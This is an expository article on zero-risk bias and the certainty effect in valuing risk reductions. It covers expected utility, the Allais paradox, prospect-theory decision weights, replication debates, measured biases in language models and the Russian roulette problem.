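# Zero-Risk Bias and the Certainty Effect in Valuing Risk Reduction

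## What it means to value a reduction in risk

People often pay more to remove a risk completely than to cut a larger risk by the same amount or more. Economists and psychologists have studied this pattern for decades, partly because governments, firms and households have limited money for safety, and what they spend on removing the last trace of one hazard they cannot spend on reducing another. The pattern is best known as zero-risk bias, although that term properly covers only part of the subject.

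A health officer can fund only one of two programmes in a district of 10,000 people. Programme A lowers everyone's yearly risk of a serious illness from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which prevents 30 cases a year. Programme B lowers the yearly risk of a different, equally serious illness from 2 in 1,000 to zero, which prevents 20 cases a year. B is still attractive because it would permanently eliminate one illness from the district.

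The baseline risk is the level of risk before a programme starts, and the residual risk is the level that remains afterwards. The absolute reduction is the baseline minus the residual risk, which is 3 in 1,000 for A and 2 in 1,000 for B. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline, which is 60 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. The two measures therefore rank the programmes in opposite orders, and only the absolute reduction measures how many cases are prevented. A relative reduction means little without the baseline, since eliminating any risk is a 100 per cent reduction, however small the risk was. Halving a risk of 2 in 100 spares 1,000 people in every 100,000, while halving a risk of 2 in 100,000 spares one.

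### Willingness to pay

To compare a risk reduction with its cost, economists estimate people's willingness to pay for it, meaning the most they would give up to get it. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay up to $142 to lower this year's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this same figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Mean estimates in the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* range from about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries to between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries,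 with income as perhaps the most important determinant.

An agency that applies a single figure of this kind values small risk reductions of the same size equally. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $142 whether it lowers the risk from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000 or from 1 in 100,000 to zero. Whether a sensible individual would also value the two equally depends on the standard for sensible choice under risk, which is usually expected utility.

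### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is in a particular person's eyes. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and summed:

EU = p₁·u(outcome 1) + p₂·u(outcome 2) + …

Utilities come from a person's own preferences. In one example, a healthy year has a utility of 1 and a year with pneumonia has a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed year with a bad rash and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a healthy year and a 10 per cent chance of a year with pneumonia, then the year with the rash has a utility of 0.9 for that person.

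In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Two require that the person can rank all the options and that the ranking contains no circles. The other two, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, are directly relevant to zero risk.

Independence requires that a preference between two options depend only on how they differ. Suppose a vaccine prevents 2 cases of pneumonia per 1,000 people and gives 10 other people per 1,000 a rash. In one village the baseline risk of pneumonia is 2 in 1,000, so the vaccine eliminates it. In another the baseline is 5 in 1,000, so the vaccine reduces it to 3 in 1,000. Each villager's year can be treated as a draw from 1,000 tickets. In both villages, the vaccine changes two tickets from pneumonia to health and ten from health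 to rash, and leaves the other 988 unchanged. Those 988 tickets are all marked "healthy" in the first village, and three of them are marked "pneumonia" in the second, but they should not affect the decision because the vaccine doesn't change them. Someone who would accept the vaccine in one village should therefore accept it in the other.

With the utilities above, the vaccine raises expected utility from 0.998 to 0.999 in the first village and from 0.995 to 0.996 in the second, a gain of 0.001 in each. If each of the health officer's two illnesses has a utility of 0, programme A raises each resident's expected utility by 0.003 and programme B raises it by 0.002.

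The remaining condition, continuity, rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable in return for some improvement. Many people reject this in the abstract, since they would never stake their lives for $10. Yet they will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, which carries a small chance of death. Under expected utility, then, reducing a risk to zero is like any other reduction, with a finite value proportional to its size.

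People have long disputed whether a rational person must satisfy these conditions. Independence looks compelling when stated in general terms, but many thoughtful people violate it in choices between sure and risky prizes like those the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, and they often stand by their choices.

### Why the starting point should hardly matter

Expected utility also yields a price. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider a person with wealth w who faces a probability p of dying and can buy a reduction of r. The most this person would pay is the sum m that leaves expected utility where it was:

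(p − r)·U(dead, w − m) + (1 − p + r)·U(alive, w − m) = p·U(dead, w) + (1 − p)·U(alive, w)

For a small reduction, m is roughly r times the difference in utility between living and dying, divided by the average worth of a dollar to that person. The baseline p affects m only through the average worth of a dollar, because a dollar may be worth less to someone who will not live to spend it. The formula therefore predicts that people should pay about the same for equal small reductions at any baseline, and about twice as much for a reduction twice as large.

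Valuations can depart from this rule for two ordinary reasons. Pratt and Zeckhauser call one of them the "dead-anyway" effect: the more likely a person is to die regardless, the less they expect to lose by spending money now. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. At low baselines the effect is tiny. Even if money were worthless after death, the equation implies that a fall from 5 to 3 in 1,000 would be worth only about 0.3 per cent more than a fall from 2 in 1,000 to zero. At a baseline of one in two, a small reduction would be worth twice what it is worth near zero. In both cases the effect favours the cut that starts from the higher risk, which is the opposite of preferring the cut that reaches zero.

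The other reason is that each payment leaves less money for the next, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect. In their worked example, a person with a wealth of 50 units and a 0.25 chance of dying would pay 15.7 units, nearly a third of their wealth, to lower that chance to 0.1875. For three more equal reductions, ending at zero, the same formula gives payments of about 9.8, 6.4 and 4.3 units. The last payment is the smallest because the buyer has less money by then and is more likely to live to need it. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, derived the same decline in willingness to pay for non-fatal injuries caused by household products.

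Breyer and Felder point out in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) that the dead-anyway argument assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance suited to their risk. In *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life* (1993), Horowitz and Carson found that direct tests of whether people pay more to reduce a risk when its baseline is higher had given mixed results, though respondents in their own survey did prefer to reduce the risks with higher baselines.

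Survey answers often don't fit even the simplest part of the prediction, that willingness to pay depends on the size of the reduction. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, cite an analysis of 405 valuation studies in which fewer than 20 per cent found any statistical relation between the two. One explanation they consider is that respondents struggle to understand changes as small as 1 in 100,000. If so, zero may appeal to people partly because it is the one figure in the question that everybody understands.

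### Three claims that look alike

Against this background, writers on the subject make three different claims, often under one name.

The certainty effect is the tendency, in choices between gambles, to give certain outcomes more weight relative to probable ones than their probabilities warrant. A villager shows this effect by accepting ten rashes per 1,000 to remove the last two cases of pneumonia, but refusing the same trade when three cases would remain. The choice need not involve a price. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe the effect for risks to life: people value a fall in the probability of death from 0.3 to 0.2 less than a fall from 0.1 to zero. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained the effect in 1979 with decision weights, the weights that people give to probabilities when they choose. The evidence for this effect is the broadest of the three, though much of it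 concerns prizes of money.

A certainty premium is the extra money people will pay for a risk reduction because it brings the risk to zero. To detect one, a researcher has to ask people how much they would pay for each of several successive reductions and check whether they would pay more for the last one than for those before it. Viscusi and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 consumers about a hypothetical insecticide and a hypothetical toilet bowl cleaner. The amount consumers would pay for a further reduction fell, then jumped at the final step to zero. This is good evidence that the premium can exist, but weaker evidence of its size, because the researchers designed the study to test hypotheses, not to estimate how much the wider population would pay.

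Zero-risk bias involves giving up some safety. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) defines it as a preference for cleaning up one site completely even when spreading the same resources over two sites would save more lives.

A person can place a premium on certainty without showing zero-risk bias. Suppose a resident of the health officer's district values each reduction of 1 in 1,000 at $10, so programme A is worth $30 and programme B is worth $20. If the resident adds a certainty premium of $5 to B, they still choose A. They would choose B, which lets more people fall ill, only if the premium exceeded $10, or half the ordinary value of B's reduction. The bias can also occur without the premium, for instance when someone compares only the percentage reductions, 100 per cent and 60 per cent. Evidence of one is therefore poor evidence of the other,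 and evidence of a premium does little to show how common the bias is.

Popular accounts tend to conflate the three and misreport the studies. Viscusi and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay for safer household products and published the results in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. Insight Decode's *(Behavioural Science) #39 Zero-Risk Bias* (2026) instead credits them with an experiment in which people divided a cleanup budget between two chemical risks, published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*. The Decision Lab's *Why do we seek certainty in risky situations?* gets the products right but the risks wrong, describing falls "from 5/15,000 cases to 0/15,000" where the survey used 5 in 10,000. It also reports that most people prefer a cut from 5 per cent to zero over a cut from 50 to 25 per cent, citing a marketing handbook.

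Retellings distort the landfill survey most. *Zero Risk Bias*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes two waste sites with the survey's numbers of cancer cases and two cleanups that would each save four lives. People "overwhelmingly" choose to clean up the smaller site, according to the post. In the survey itself, Baron and colleagues offered three cleanups that would each prevent six cases, and 18 per cent of respondents gave first place to the one that cleared the smaller site. When that cleanup would prevent one case fewer than the others, the share was 11 per cent.

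## Allais's choices between sure and risky prizes

The certainty effect first attracted attention in choices about money. In 1952 Maurice Allais put several choices between gambles to economists at a conference in Paris, and in 1953 he published the best-known pair in the journal *Econometrica*. The first question offers two options:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million francs, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

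The second question offers two more:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million francs, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million francs, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and then D, and each choice looks sensible on its own. A guarantees a fortune, and choosing B means risking it. In the second question people will probably win nothing whichever option they choose, so a 10 per cent chance and an 11 per cent chance look much alike, and they choose the larger prize.

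### Why no utilities fit both choices

Under expected utility, someone who prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100),

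which is the reverse of the earlier result. The contradiction holds however cautious the person is and however much they like money. If u(0) is set at 0, A over B requires 500 million francs to be worth less than 1.1 times as much as 100 million, and D over C requires it to be worth more than 1.1 times as much.

A draw from 100 tickets shows where independence comes in. Prizes are in millions of francs.

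| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The other 89 tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks, 100 million in the first question and nothing in the second. Independence requires a person to ignore these 89 tickets, which are like the 988 villagers whom the vaccine leaves unchanged.

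Allais thought that a sensible person could make the same choices as his audience by valuing security when it was within reach. For such a person, ticket 1 is worse in B, where it removes the certainty of a fortune, than in D, where it slightly raises an already high chance of winning nothing. Allais thought the independence condition was at fault, a view that some philosophers have since defended. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of expected utility, at first made the same two choices. He then set the options out as tickets, decided that his preference for D had been an error, and switched to C.

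### Smaller sums, and losses

Few people have ever chosen between fortunes, so Allais's question might reveal little about ordinary decisions. Kahneman and Tversky used smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979), stated in Israeli pounds when a typical family's income was about 3,000 a month. One question offered a choice between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Eighty-two per cent of respondents chose the certain sum. The next question removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a choice between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. This time 83 per cent chose the gamble with the larger prize. Sixty-one per cent made both majority choices, so most respondents switched from the smaller prize to the larger one when the smaller was no longer certain.

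Another set of questions divides both probabilities by four. Under expected utility theory, this cannot change anyone's ranking of the options, because it shrinks the difference in their expected utilities without changing which is higher.

| Choice | Smaller amount | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| Win 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 with a chance of 80% | 80% chose this | 20% |
| Win 3,000 with a chance of 25%, or 4,000 with a chance of 20% | 35% | 65% chose this |
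| Lose 3,000 for certain, or 4,000 with a chance of 80% | 8% | 92% chose this |
| Lose 3,000 with a chance of 25%, or 4,000 with a chance of 20% | 58% chose this | 42% |

Economists call this kind of switch the common ratio effect. The certainty effect is the special case in which one of the original options is certain.

In the third row, nearly everyone risked a bigger loss to avoid a certain smaller one. Certainty thus makes a gain more attractive and a loss more repellent. These two effects conflict in decisions about safety, because eliminating a hazard guarantees that it will do no harm, but the fee is a sure loss.

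### Decision weights

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the decision weights with which they had explained these choices:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

When c is 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values make the curve steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that impossibility and certainty act as reference points, and that a change in probability has less impact the further it lies from both. They estimated c from the choices of 25 graduate students and found medians of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

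With the figure for gains, raising the chance of a prize from 99 per cent to certainty adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.009. In option B, the 500 million francs get the weight w(0.10) and the 100 million get w(0.99) − w(0.10). A person then prefers A to B if 500 million is worth less than about 1.47 times as much as 100 million, and D to C if it is worth more than about 1.05 times as much, so anyone between these two ratios can make both of Allais's choices. However, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of how value grows with money would make 500 million worth about 4.1 times as much as 100 million, and a person with that ratio would choose B and D. Their formula therefore fits Allais's choices only if the value of extra money falls much faster at very large sums than it did in their experiment.

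The loss figure of 0.69 matters more for the value of reducing a risk. The table shows how much the weight on a loss falls at each step.

| Fall in the chance of a loss | Weight removed |
|---|---|
| 55% to 50% | 0.032 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.059 |
| 5% to zero | 0.111 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.023 |
| 1% to zero | 0.040 |

Going from 1 per cent to zero removes about 1.75 times as much weight as going from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, although both steps prevent the same number of losses. The formula reverses the order of the health officer's two programmes. Programme A's cut from 5 to 2 in 1,000 removes a weight of 0.0115, and programme B's cut from 2 in 1,000 to zero removes 0.0135. A resident who weighted risks this way would choose B, although A prevents more cases. So the curve alone can produce zero-risk bias because it is steepest at zero, even though it has no jump there.

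These small-risk figures extend the formula beyond its evidence, since Tversky and Kahneman called the fit reasonably good only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The students' own answers are more reliable. The median student treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8, and a 25 per cent chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $23.50. Removing the last 5 percentage points of risk was therefore worth $8, while each of the four 5-point steps above them was worth a little under $4 on average. To escape a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4, the median student would have given up $14. The losses were hypothetical, and a sample of 25 graduate students can't show how common the pattern is, but their answers do show that people can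 hold a certainty premium for money, with no illness or danger involved.

### When people value a gamble below its worst prize

Decision weights still place the value of a gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes. In 2006 the economists Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported an experiment in which people valued a gamble below its worst outcome. People would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 bookshop gift certificate, but others would pay only $16.12 for a lottery ticket that was sure to win either that certificate or one worth $100. They called this the uncertainty effect and suggested that uncertainty lowers the value of an option directly, apart from any bad outcomes it might bring. If so, people would have a reason to pay extra to eliminate the last of a risk that no weighting of probabilities could capture.

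Other researchers suspected that people had misread the question. In *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009) put two gift certificates into a bag in front of their subjects and asked what they would pay to draw one. In all three pricing tasks, subjects offered significantly more for the draw than other subjects did for the worse prize alone. Rydval and colleagues also describe a study by Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen in which only 29 to 43 per cent of people understood a lottery described purely in words. Understanding rose to between 69 and 87 per cent when the description used a coin flip or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among people who failed the comprehension test.

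Confusion didn't fully explain the effect. Uri Simonsohn, in *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008), found it again after rewording the instructions, and between 79 and 92 per cent of participants in a related experiment passed comprehension tests. To test whether people fear the disappointment of missing the better prize, Newman and Mochon, in *Why are lotteries valued less?* (2012), made the two prizes equally good. People offered about $40 for a $50 certificate from either of two bookshops, but only $14.21 for a lottery between the two. People also offered less for an airline voucher with an even chance of an upgrade to first class than for the plain voucher, $181 against $249.

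Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016) later offered a better explanation in *When Risk is Weird*. The earlier studies had compared an ordinary purchase with a strange one, since shops do not sell coin flips, so they added strange purchases that carried no risk. People offered $43.50 for a $50 gift card bought outright, but $29.44 when they had to pay to open a locked box containing the same card. When the box held a card worth either $50 or $100, the average offer was $25.23. About $14 of the $18 drop came from the box, and the remaining $4 was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

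The way researchers ask the question also affects the answers. Across seven studies, Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, traced the apparent dislike of risk to open-ended questions about price. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, had people choose between $25 in cash and either a $50 gift card or a lottery for a card worth $50 or $100. In their first survey, 36.5 per cent took the cash over the certain card, and 61.5 per cent took it over the better lottery. Adding a sentence saying that everyone would win at least a $50 card cut the second figure to 44.7 per cent. In another survey, describing the lottery as 50 winners of each card in every 100 players removed the effect, as did letting people choose a small real bonus.

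The uncertainty effect is therefore weak evidence that people dislike uncertainty itself. It is better evidence of how survey questions affect answers, because a stated price can fall by a third when a question includes an unexplained step. A researcher measuring a certainty premium needs to change the risk between questions without also changing how strange the purchase seems.

### How well the certainty effect holds up

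Allais's pattern has a much better replication record than the uncertainty effect. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between them, though the effects were somewhat weaker. The contrasts covered six departures from expected utility, including the certainty effect. The study reused the original hypothetical questions, so any peculiarities in them could also have affected its results.

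Tversky and Kahneman had also found the pattern in choices without stated probabilities. They offered 156 money managers prizes that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In one question, 68 per cent preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that might pay $75,000 or nothing. Another question removed a $25,000 prize common to both options, and 77 per cent then preferred the chance of $75,000. Just over half of the managers made both choices. Expertise may help a little, though. In a 2005 experiment by John List and Michael Haigh, professional traders violated expected utility theory less often than students did.

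Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko were more sceptical, judging the paradox fragile in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), a meta-analysis of experiments of Allais's type. The paradox tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, and some designs reverse it. The famous examples have features that favour it, since Allais's own question has large hypothetical prizes and Kahneman and Tversky's has a middle prize of 2,400 against a top prize of 2,500. The meta-analysis is compatible with the finding of Ruggeri and colleagues that particular questions reliably produce the pattern, because it showed only that many other questions do not.

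Researchers also dispute whether certainty explains these choices. In Allais's first question, the sure option is also the only one that guarantees a prize. Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2021) separated the two features by adding a third choice, in which neither option offered a certain amount but one still guaranteed a prize. Among people who had made Allais's choices, they found significant evidence of an aversion to winning nothing and no significant evidence of an attraction to certainty. For risks to health or life, the difference may matter less, because a measure that reduces the risk to zero both makes the outcome certain and rules out the worst one.

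James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, by contrast, argued in *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2011) that people value certainty in itself. Expected utility described choices well when every option was uncertain, but near certainty it failed for about 40 per cent of subjects. Probability weights that curve gradually, as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, did not fit these results, and a direct preference for certainty fitted them better. If they are right, part of the certainty premium should appear only when a risk falls to exactly zero, and a cut from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million should attract little of it.

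Reddinger (2024), *Temptation*, tested the effect of certainty on choices about work instead of prizes. Participants divided a batch of dull counting tasks between one day and the same day a week later. Some knew their decision would take effect, while others knew it had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. When the decision was certain to count, participants on average gave later work about 58 per cent of the weight they gave to work due that day. When it had a 10 per cent chance of counting, they showed no significant preference for delay. Many laboratory experiments pay out on only one randomly chosen decision, so even a "sure" prize is unlikely to be paid. These experiments may therefore understate the effect of certainty.

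### Noise and complexity

Since 2024, several economists have argued that much of the pattern does not reflect people's preferences. One argument is that dividing both probabilities by four also makes the difference between the options smaller, so people who choose somewhat carelessly make more random errors. In an extreme case, 70 people out of 100 slightly prefer a sure 3,000, while 30 strongly prefer the chance of 4,000. With the original probabilities, 70 people choose the sure sum. With the reduced ones, the 70 can barely tell the options apart and split evenly, while the 30 still choose the larger prize, so 65 people now choose it even though nobody's preferences have changed.

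To get round this, Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen, Ted O'Donoghue, Jason Somerville and Charles Sprenger (2024) asked 900 people to state values in both versions of the problem. Comparing these values in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, they reported no systematic preference of Allais's kind. The same people showed the usual effect when they made direct choices, but noise could account for it. This seriously challenges the common ratio evidence in the table above. It affects Allais's own pair less, because removing a shared chance of a prize does not shrink the difference between the options.

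In Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), subjects valued ordinary lotteries, each shown as a set of boxes, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. They also valued "mirrors" of the same lotteries, which paid the average of all the boxes with certainty. Each mirror was worth exactly that average, but subjects overvalued mirrors with a few valuable boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, as if they were weighting probabilities that did not exist. Those who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show the strongest pattern with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when a sum is hard to work out.

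Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that many of Oprea's subjects had not understood the mirrors. Most had made errors on the comprehension questions, and those who made none valued mirrors close to their true worth but still showed the familiar pattern for lotteries. If the reply is right, confusion produced the resemblance between the two tasks, and probability weighting still occurs among people who understand what they are choosing. Separately, Feldman and Ferraro (2024) and Shubatt and Yang (2024) found that the usual overweighting of small probabilities reverses when researchers elicit valuations in a different way.

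The dispute matters for safety because the two explanations lead to different advice. If people give the last percentage point extra weight because they care about being safe for certain, an agency has some reason to respect that. If they do so because "zero" is easier to evaluate than "2 in 1,000", a clearer presentation should shrink the premium, and most people would presumably welcome the correction. The experiments so far suggest that error plays a substantial role in choices about modest sums of money, but they do not settle how much of the premium would remain after a clear explanation when the stake is a serious illness.

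### Language models

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave language models hundreds of variations on the choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and on its scaled-down version. They scored each model by the share of answers that picked the smaller prize when it was certain, minus the share that picked it when it was not. A model with no certainty effect would score 0, and one that always switched would score 1.

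OpenAI's original GPT-3, trained only to predict text, scored 0.00. Two successors that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions scored 0.24 and 0.67, and the higher-scoring one had also learned from human ratings of its answers. The open model Mistral went from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction training, and Google's T5 from 0.09 to 0.17. The comparison is imperfect because Itzhak and colleagues measured which candidate answer the untuned models assigned the higher probability, but read the answers the tuned models wrote. All of these models are now several generations old.

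Later work complicated the idea that instruction training creates the bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky swapped the instruction data between models and measured more than 30 biases. Models that shared their original text training had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data. Instruction training therefore seems to bring out or strengthen tendencies the models had already acquired from human writing. Another 2025 study, *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, fitted prospect theory's equations to language models' choices and found the fit unreliable, especially when words such as "maybe" replaced numerical probabilities in the questions.

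## Paying to remove bullets in Russian roulette

Richard Zeckhauser devised a problem in which someone is forced to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can first pay to have one bullet removed. The question is whether the person would pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none. Either purchase lowers the probability of death by 1/6. Kahneman and Tversky described the problem in 1979 and wrote that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet.

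A later version, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed in 1988, compares removing one bullet of four with removing both bullets of two. The economist Steven Landsburg posed it to readers of his blog, The Big Questions, in the 2011 post *Another Rationality Test*, asking them to assume that the victim has no heirs they care about. He reported that almost everybody would pay more to remove both of two. That answer looks even safer in this version, since it lowers the chance of death from one third to zero, while removing one of four lowers it from two thirds to one half. Neither Landsburg nor Kahneman and Tversky gave a count of answers, so "most people" is an impression. Landsburg admitted that he had given the common answer himself.

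### What expected utility implies

Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a utility of 0 however much money is left. The most the victim would pay is the sum that leaves expected utility unchanged. Call it x for both bullets of two, y for one of four and z for the only bullet:

u(W − x) = (4/6)·u(W)

(3/6)·u(W − y) = (2/6)·u(W), so u(W − y) = (4/6)·u(W)

u(W − z) = (5/6)·u(W)

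The first two lines give the same value for life after payment, so x equals y. The third line gives a higher value, so z is smaller than both. Under expected utility, then, one common answer should be a tie and the other should be reversed. Giacomo Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) includes the one-or-four comparison as an exercise, with glasses of poison and a die in place of the gun. The solution is that anyone who would pay more to remove the only poisoned glass must, if they obey the axioms, prefer being alive with less money to being alive with more.

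Suppose the victim has $100,000 and the utility of being alive is the square root of wealth. To remove one of four bullets, they would pay until the square root of their remaining wealth was two thirds of its starting value. That leaves four ninths of their money, so they would pay $55,556. They would pay the same to remove both bullets if there were two, and $30,556 to remove the bullet if there were only one. Square-root utility makes being alive with no money no better than death, which is an extreme assumption. It affects the sizes of the payments but not their order.

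| Bullets in the gun | Chance of survival if one is removed | Most the victim would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises from 5/6 to 1 | $30,556 |
| 2 | rises from 4/6 to 5/6 | $36,000 |
| 3 | rises from 3/6 to 4/6 | $43,750 |
| 4 | rises from 2/6 to 3/6 | $55,556 |
| 5 | rises from 1/6 to 2/6 | $75,000 |

The price depends on the proportion by which the chance of survival rises. Going from 2/6 to 3/6 raises it by half, and so does going from 4/6 to certainty. Removing one bullet of five is worth as much as removing three of three, because both double the chance of survival. The total price is also the same whether the victim removes the bullets together or one at a time. A victim facing two bullets would pay $36,000 to remove one, then $19,556 of the remaining $64,000 to remove the other, for a total of $55,556.

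### Why the dead-anyway effect is so large here

Landsburg reached the same result without equations. A six-chamber gun with two bullets carries the same risk as a three-chamber gun with one, so emptying either should be worth the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the captors execute the victim at once or make the victim play with the three-chamber gun. If the victim is executed, the price agreed for emptying the gun doesn't matter. If not, the victim faces the same three-chamber gun as before, so they should offer the same price. This situation is identical to playing with a six-chamber gun holding four bullets when the victim can pay to remove only one, because the other three kill the victim half the time either way.

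This is the dead-anyway effect at a high baseline risk. Removing one of four bullets is half as likely to save the victim as removing both of two. The payment is also half as likely to matter to the victim, because the three remaining bullets leave a one-in-two chance of dying, when they would have no use for the money. These two differences cancel, so the victim should be willing to pay the same amount in both cases.

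One reader of the blog, who valued his life at V, calculated that he should pay V/3 to remove both of two bullets but only V/6 to remove one of four. In the four-bullet case, he had set the value of buying at V/2 − P, where P is the price. Landsburg replied that it should be (V − P)/2, since the buyer loses the money only if he lives. With that change, both answers are V/3.

Another reader asked why the argument would not also keep the price the same if a coin toss decided between the three-chamber gun and immediate release, since the gun again matters only half the time. The price falls in this case because a victim who is released is alive and has less money after paying. The total risk is one in six, so the price is the same as for removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun, $30,556 in the example.

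Several readers said they would pay everything they owned in either case. That is consistent with expected utility for anyone who would much rather be alive and penniless than dead. Such a person would pay the same to remove both of two bullets as to remove one of four, because either is worth more to them than all the money they have.

### When the money would go to heirs

Removing both of two bullets is worth the same to the victim as removing one of four only if, as stipulated, the victim doesn't care at all about what they leave to heirs. A victim who cares even slightly loses something by paying to remove one of four bullets even if they die, which still happens half the time. A victim who pays to remove both of two always survives, so concern for heirs doesn't affect how much they would pay. A victim who cares about heirs should therefore pay more to remove both of two, as most people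 say they would.

Every column of the table still uses the $100,000 and the square roots, and dying with the full sum is equally bad in each. Only the value of money after death differs.

| Purchase | Money is worthless after death | Money matters as much after death as in life | Money matters twice as much after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bullet of four | $55,556 | $30,556 | $20,988 |
| The only bullet | $30,556 | $30,556 | $30,556 |
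| Both bullets of two | $55,556 | $55,556 | $55,556 |

In the middle column, only the absolute reduction in risk matters, so people should pay the same for equal reductions. The last column, in which people should pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, could apply to some people. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that a dollar can be worth more after death than during life to someone whose family depends on their earnings, and that buying life insurance may be a sign of this. But they treat the opposite case as the usual one, and the common choice to pay more for the only bullet is still a mistake for most people.

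The source of the money matters in another way, because the dead-anyway effect doesn't apply to payers who are in no danger. Suppose 600 hostages each face their own revolver and a relief fund pays the captors to remove bullets. On average, removing one bullet of four from every gun would save 100 people, removing the only bullet would also save 100, and removing both of two would save 200. The fund's donors should therefore pay twice as much for the last of these as for either of the others. Pratt and Zeckhauser similarly argue that a government should not simply match what people at high risk would pay, because it spends money raised from everyone. They propose asking what people would agree to before they knew their own wealth or level of risk, which removes the dead-anyway effect.

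The Russian roulette problem can also be posed as a game show. A contestant picks one of six boxes, some of them empty and the rest holding $100,000. Before picking, they can pay to have both empty boxes filled if two are empty, or one filled if four are empty. If the payment comes out of the prize, and only if they win, a contestant who cares about the average sum they take home should pay up to $33,333 in either case. If they must pay in advance from their own pocket, filling both of two is still worth $33,333, but filling one of four is worth only $16,667. People who feel sure that they should pay more to fill both of two may be thinking of the money as already theirs.

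### Accepting the result or resisting it

Several people who gave the common answer decided that they had been wrong. The game theorist Ken Binmore changed his mind when he learned that his answer was inconsistent with preferring life to death and more money to less. Landsburg mostly agreed, and thought that studying such failures could improve decisions in more likely situations. Jeffrey also sided with expected utility in "Biting the Bayesian Bullet", but he thought that people who pay more to empty the gun are losing their nerve, not being stupid.

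Anyone who wants to defend the common answer under Landsburg's stipulation has to change either the outcomes or the theory.

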